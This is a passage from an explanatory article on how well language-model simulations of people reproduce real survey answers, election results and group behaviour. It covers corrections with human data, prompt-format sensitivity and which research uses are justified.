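Most of the polls' advantage came from their smaller lean. All 14 races shared the same political climate, so the lean is closer to one observation than to fourteen, and the simulation might have done better by chance in another year. Verasight sells human surveys, so the result serves its interests, but it used a recent model and a sensible method. Even the polls' modest advantage contradicts the idea that simulated voters can already replace real ones.

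It is also unclear how much of the simulation's accuracy came from the language model, because the adjusted population table already contained a lot of information about how each state votes. A useful comparison would be a forecast without simulated people that shifts each state's 2024 margin by the national change in party identification.

Among the simulated voters, most differences between demographic groups were in the right direction but too small. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, probably because a persona prompt contains few clues to how such people will vote, as with GPT-3 and independents.

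A forecast of the House elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then went through the stages by which people are thought to answer survey questions. These additions moved the estimate towards the Democrats, in line with polls at the time, but much too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

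Polls can differ from election results, and if House polls leaned Republican by the same 3.8 points as the Senate polls, the simulation's error would be about 6 points instead of 10. Even so, one simulation was too Republican and the other too Democratic. The lean apparently depended on the model, the prompt and the information in the prompt, so pollsters can't measure it once and subtract it, and they can't know its size before the votes are counted.

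### When individuals match and the group doesn't

A poll adds up separate answers, but many social outcomes arise because people react to each other. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves with a small example that a simulation can match every individual's rate of action and still predict the opposite group outcome.

Call the two people Ann and Ben. In the first round, each chooses red or blue at random. In the second round, Ann repeats her choice, and the question is whether Ben's choice matches hers. If Ben can't see what Ann chose, he repeats his own choice. If he can see it, the real Ben copies Ann, while the simulated Ben does the opposite. The table shows their second-round choices, with Ann's first:

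| First round | Ben can't see Ann's choice | Real Ben sees it | Simulated Ben sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | red, red | red, red | red, blue |
| red, blue | red, blue | red, red | red, blue |
| blue, red | blue, red | blue, blue | blue, red |
| blue, blue | blue, blue | blue, blue | blue, red |
| Pairs that match | 50% | 100% | 0% |

In every column, Ann and Ben each choose red half the time. A researcher who compared only these rates would find no difference between the simulation and reality. But letting Ben see Ann's choice raises the share of matching pairs by 50 percentage points among real people and lowers it by 50 percentage points in the simulation.

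The researcher could have noticed the problem by checking what Ben does after seeing red and after seeing blue. If simulated people respond as real people do to every possible history, and the surroundings change in the same way, the group outcome must match too. But no experiment can cover every possible history. In a two-person game with two options each, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories before the tenth round. Researchers therefore have to assume that responses to the histories they tested carry over to the rest.

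Zheng and colleagues give a second example, in which the simulation gets individual decisions wrong. Suppose a change in the rules raises the share of people who believe cooperation is worthwhile from 25% to 75%. Real people cooperate only if they believe this. The simulated people hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, perhaps because later training made the model agreeable. The change then raises real cooperation by 50 percentage points but has no effect on simulated cooperation.

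Too little variety can have an equally large effect. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, point to the threshold models that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. In his best-known example, each of 100 people in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If a simulated crowd has the same average threshold, 49.5, but everyone's threshold is between 40 and 59, there is no riot because nobody is willing to start one.

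Real crowds may be unpredictable for the same reason. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would consist of one person. A survey could hardly measure thresholds that precisely, so even a very good simulation might give only a range of outcomes. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half checked whether the agents' behaviour varied enough, and most of those found less variety than among people.

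### Stating an effect and producing it

To measure how serious these problems are, Zheng and colleagues turned 30 classic social experiments into simulations. Each changes one condition, such as a penalty, who can see what, or who is connected to whom. The agents have personality traits, ages and education levels taken from real survey participants, and they interact over several rounds without being told what the study is about. The score depends only on the agents' actions, such as votes, offers and contributions.

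Eight models ran the simulations and also answered a direct question about which way each effect goes. The score for both tasks is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so random guessing scores about 0. GLM-5.3 came first in both:

| Task for GLM-5.3 | Right direction (%) | No effect (%) | Wrong direction (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the effect | 92.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.847 |
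| Producing it through agents | 66.0 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 0.453 |

The other seven models scored between 0.533 and 0.800 for stating effects and between 0.140 and 0.307 for producing them. The gap also depended on the subject. In experiments on social psychology and group processes, the models' average scores for the two tasks were almost equal, at 0.521 and 0.508. In experiments on networks and communication, the models averaged 0.596 for stating effects but 0.011 for producing them, so the agents did no better than chance.

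Descriptions of classic experiments are common in the training text, so recall probably raised the scores for stating effects. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how well models understand people, but it is good evidence that a simulation doesn't automatically act out whatever the model has read. Even when Zheng and colleagues put GLM-5.3's own prediction into the agents' context, the score rose only to 0.520, which is not a statistically significant improvement.

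Simulations did worse when more steps separated the change from its outcome. Zheng and colleagues see this as support for their theory that errors accumulate from step to step. A simple calculation shows how quickly that could happen. If each step independently reverses the effect with a probability of 10%, the expected score after k steps is

0.8^k

or 0.80 after one step and 0.41 after four.

Random variation is another possible explanation. The scoring counts even a minute difference as an effect, so chance can determine the direction of a weak one. A longer chain of events allows more random variation. Doubling the number of agents didn't significantly improve the score, which is some evidence against this explanation. Repeating each simulation many more times would be a better test, because it would average out random errors but not systematic ones. The 30 experiments also differ in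 many ways besides the number of steps.

### Changing the format of a prompt

Rewording the general instruction that tells agents to play their roles had a larger effect than adding agents or information. When Zheng and colleagues tested different versions of the instruction, GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. A researcher could identify the best version only by using the results of the human experiments.

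Ye and three co-authors found that changing only the format of a prompt can change how often simulated players cooperate. They had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with each prompt describing a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. One version gave the description as a paragraph, and the other gave the same content as a bulleted list. The cooperation rate of GPT-5.2's agents was 76 points lower with the list. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

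Other changes had little effect. Presenting the game's history in a different format usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. The number of past events they could remember made no significant difference to how much they kept to agents who shared their views, but showing them ten posts at a time instead of five increased this separation. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which of these choices mattered.

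Ye and co-authors accept that people are also sensitive to small changes and that every scientific method depends on choices, but they distinguish changes that are part of the situation from changes that only affect how the program represents it. If an echo chamber forms only where friends already tend to agree, that is a finding about when echo chambers form. A result that depends on bullet points in a persona prompt is a finding about the program, because nothing in a real society corresponds to them.

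Ye and co-authors propose robustness audits, in which researchers deliberately vary a simulation's design choices and report which conclusions survive. Stronger claims should get more thorough audits, so a study that only explores possibilities needs a modest one, an explanation of why something happens needs more, and policy advice needs the most. The number of simulations grows quickly, since five choices with three options each produce 243 versions, and running each version 30 times takes 7,290 simulations. Ye and co-authors therefore recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim.

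An audit tests whether a simulation's results are stable, not whether they are accurate. DeepSeek's agents cooperated about equally often with either format, but real people might cooperate at a very different rate.

### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Real answers can remove a simulation's systematic error without anyone having to find its cause. Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 people and 62% of them support a policy. The researcher also surveys 500 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and simulates those same 500. Of the real people, 52% support the policy, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

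0.62 + (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.54

This works whether the error comes from stereotypes, later training or the format of the prompt, as long as it affects the 500 and the 10,000 alike. Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan explained in 2025 that human data of this kind are essential for estimates based on language models, because without them nobody can tell how large the model's errors are.

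They also require no leakage. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* similarly states that a model should have no earlier data from the experiment it simulates, and acknowledges that this is hard to enforce with models that other people have trained. Leakage can also make the correction fail. If the 500 people came from a published survey whose answers the model had memorised, 52% of their simulated counterparts would support the policy as well, so the measured error would be zero and the estimate would stay at 62%.

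A corrected estimate is right on average, but it isn't necessarily more precise than the human survey alone. The same estimate can be written as

human average + w × (0.62 − 0.60)

where w is the weight on the simulation. With w = 1, this is 0.52 + 0.02 = 0.54, as before. Let r be the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. If both vary equally and the simulated sample is much larger than the human one, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the human answers alone, is

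1 − 2wr + w²

For r = 0.2 and w = 1, this is 1.6. The researcher has made the estimate 60% more variable by adding 10,000 simulated people. The best weight is w = r, which gives

1 − r² = 0.96

so the simulation removes only 4% of the variance. The estimate becomes 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.524, which is almost the human average.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Variance removed (%) | People needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
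|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 960 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 49 | 510 |
| 0.85 | 72 | 278 |

The detailed twins built by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.197, which puts them in the top row of the table. Hewitt and colleagues' figure of 0.85 doesn't justify using the bottom row, because it measures how well GPT-4 ranked the effects of different treatments, and the table requires a correlation across individuals on the same question. A model can be good at the first task and poor at the second, because it can predict that a message is persuasive without predicting whom it persuades.

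The same approach works for experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such corrections make an estimated effect more precise, and provides software for dividing a budget between human participants and simulated answers. Miller describes a similar plan by the sociologist David Broska, in which a small pilot with human and simulated participants shows how interchangeable they are and what mixture would be worth paying for. Both plans need to be compared with cheaper ways to gain precision, such as asking participants for their opinion before they read the message. That earlier opinion will often predict their later answer with a correlation well above 0.2.

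A correction needs real people in the situation under study, so it can't help with a policy that no country has tried. Group outcomes are also harder to correct, because the sample size is the number of groups. If 500 people interact in 20 groups of 25, the researcher has only 20 observations of how a group behaves.

### Training on what people did

Another remedy is to train models on records of behaviour as well as on text. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which a team led by Marcel Binz presented in *Nature* in 2025. The team further trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people not in its training data better than the original model did. But its main task was to predict a participant's next choice from their earlier ones, which is easier than simulating someone from a short description.

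In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments of the kind social scientists want to simulate. For studies entirely absent from the training data, the new model's answers matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than the original model's did.

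That is a real improvement, since it carried over to new studies. However, a model could match the distribution of answers better just by learning how people use answer scales, for instance that their answers spread over all the options. It wouldn't have to learn any more about what changes people's minds, which matters for predicting the effect of a treatment. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which choosing models and prompts for their accuracy on individual answers didn't consistently reduce errors in treatment effects. Further training didn't help Peng and colleagues' twins either.

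An easier alternative is to put real data into the prompt. Miller describes a study by Nicole Meister and colleagues in which a model estimated how Democrats and Republicans judge the morality of drinking alcohol. Its estimates improved when the prompt included both parties' real answers to a related question, such as one about drunk driving. This worked better for opinions than for tastes. Someone who distrusts self-driving cars probably distrusts other technology too, but someone who likes books about war may or may not like mysteries.

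None of these methods has yet made simulated groups reliable. Records of individual choices contain little about how people respond to each other over many rounds, and long records of whole groups under different conditions are rare.

### From pilots to forecasts

| Use | Is it justified now? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting a study | Yes | A study with real people afterwards |
| Generating hypotheses | Yes | A separate test of each hypothesis |
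| Estimating averages | Only with correction | A random sample of the same population |
| Estimating effects | Partly, for short-term effects of messages | Results from similar experiments |
| Forecasting how a society changes | No | Records of real groups facing similar changes |

Even a mediocre simulation can be valuable in a pilot. Suppose a health agency has ten vaccination messages and can afford to test only one. If simulated effects correlate at 0.5 with the real ones across the ten messages, the message with the best simulated result will on average be about 0.77 standard deviations better than a random choice, compared with 1.54 if the agency knew the real effects. Hewitt told Miller that he would definitely run a simulation first for a study of this kind, and that trust in the model matters less when it only helps to choose messages or the wording of questions.

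Using the same pilot to decide how many participants to recruit would be risky. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, a study needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group. If the simulation predicts an effect of 0.2, that is 392 people per group. If the real effect is half as large, as it typically was for GPT-4, the study needs about 1,570 per group, and with only 392 it would probably miss the effect.

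Generating hypotheses is similarly safe, because a false one wastes only the experiment that refutes it. Agent societies may also be suitable for this use. Wu and colleagues argue that a simulation whose agents vary too little should support only claims about the general pattern of a group's behaviour, such as whether opinions tend to split into camps. Even then, a pattern in the simulation is only a reason to look for it among people.

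Estimating averages is the least promising use of simulations relative to the effort companies put into it. Smith and colleagues at Pew found that synthetic samples reproduce public opinion poorly, and the corrected estimate described above is nearly the same as the human survey it depends on. Adding a simulation to the survey would become worthwhile if its correlation with individual answers rose to 0.5 or more on questions that neither the prompt nor the training text already answers.

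Researchers who want to estimate an effect may do better to ask a model for it directly than to simulate people. Models have forecast new experiments well this way, and Zheng and colleagues' models were far better at stating effects than at producing them in simulation. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, so forecasts for other groups deserve more caution.

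A simulation used to estimate a policy's effect must also reproduce the reasons for people's behaviour. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of pregnant women who miss automated health calls. Some distrust the caller, while others share a phone with their household. Suppose 40% miss the calls, half for each reason. A simulation in which all of them distrust the caller would match the 40%. But it would predict that a more trusted voice could reach all of them, when it could reach at most half.

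Forecasting how a society would change combines all these difficulties. The simulated people have to act for the right reasons, vary enough, and respond to each other as real people do over many steps, in a situation for which there may be no human data. A city considering a traffic charge could still simulate its residents' reactions to find objections that planners had overlooked. But to estimate how many people would stop driving, it would do better to look at cities that have introduced a charge, or to try its own on a few roads first.
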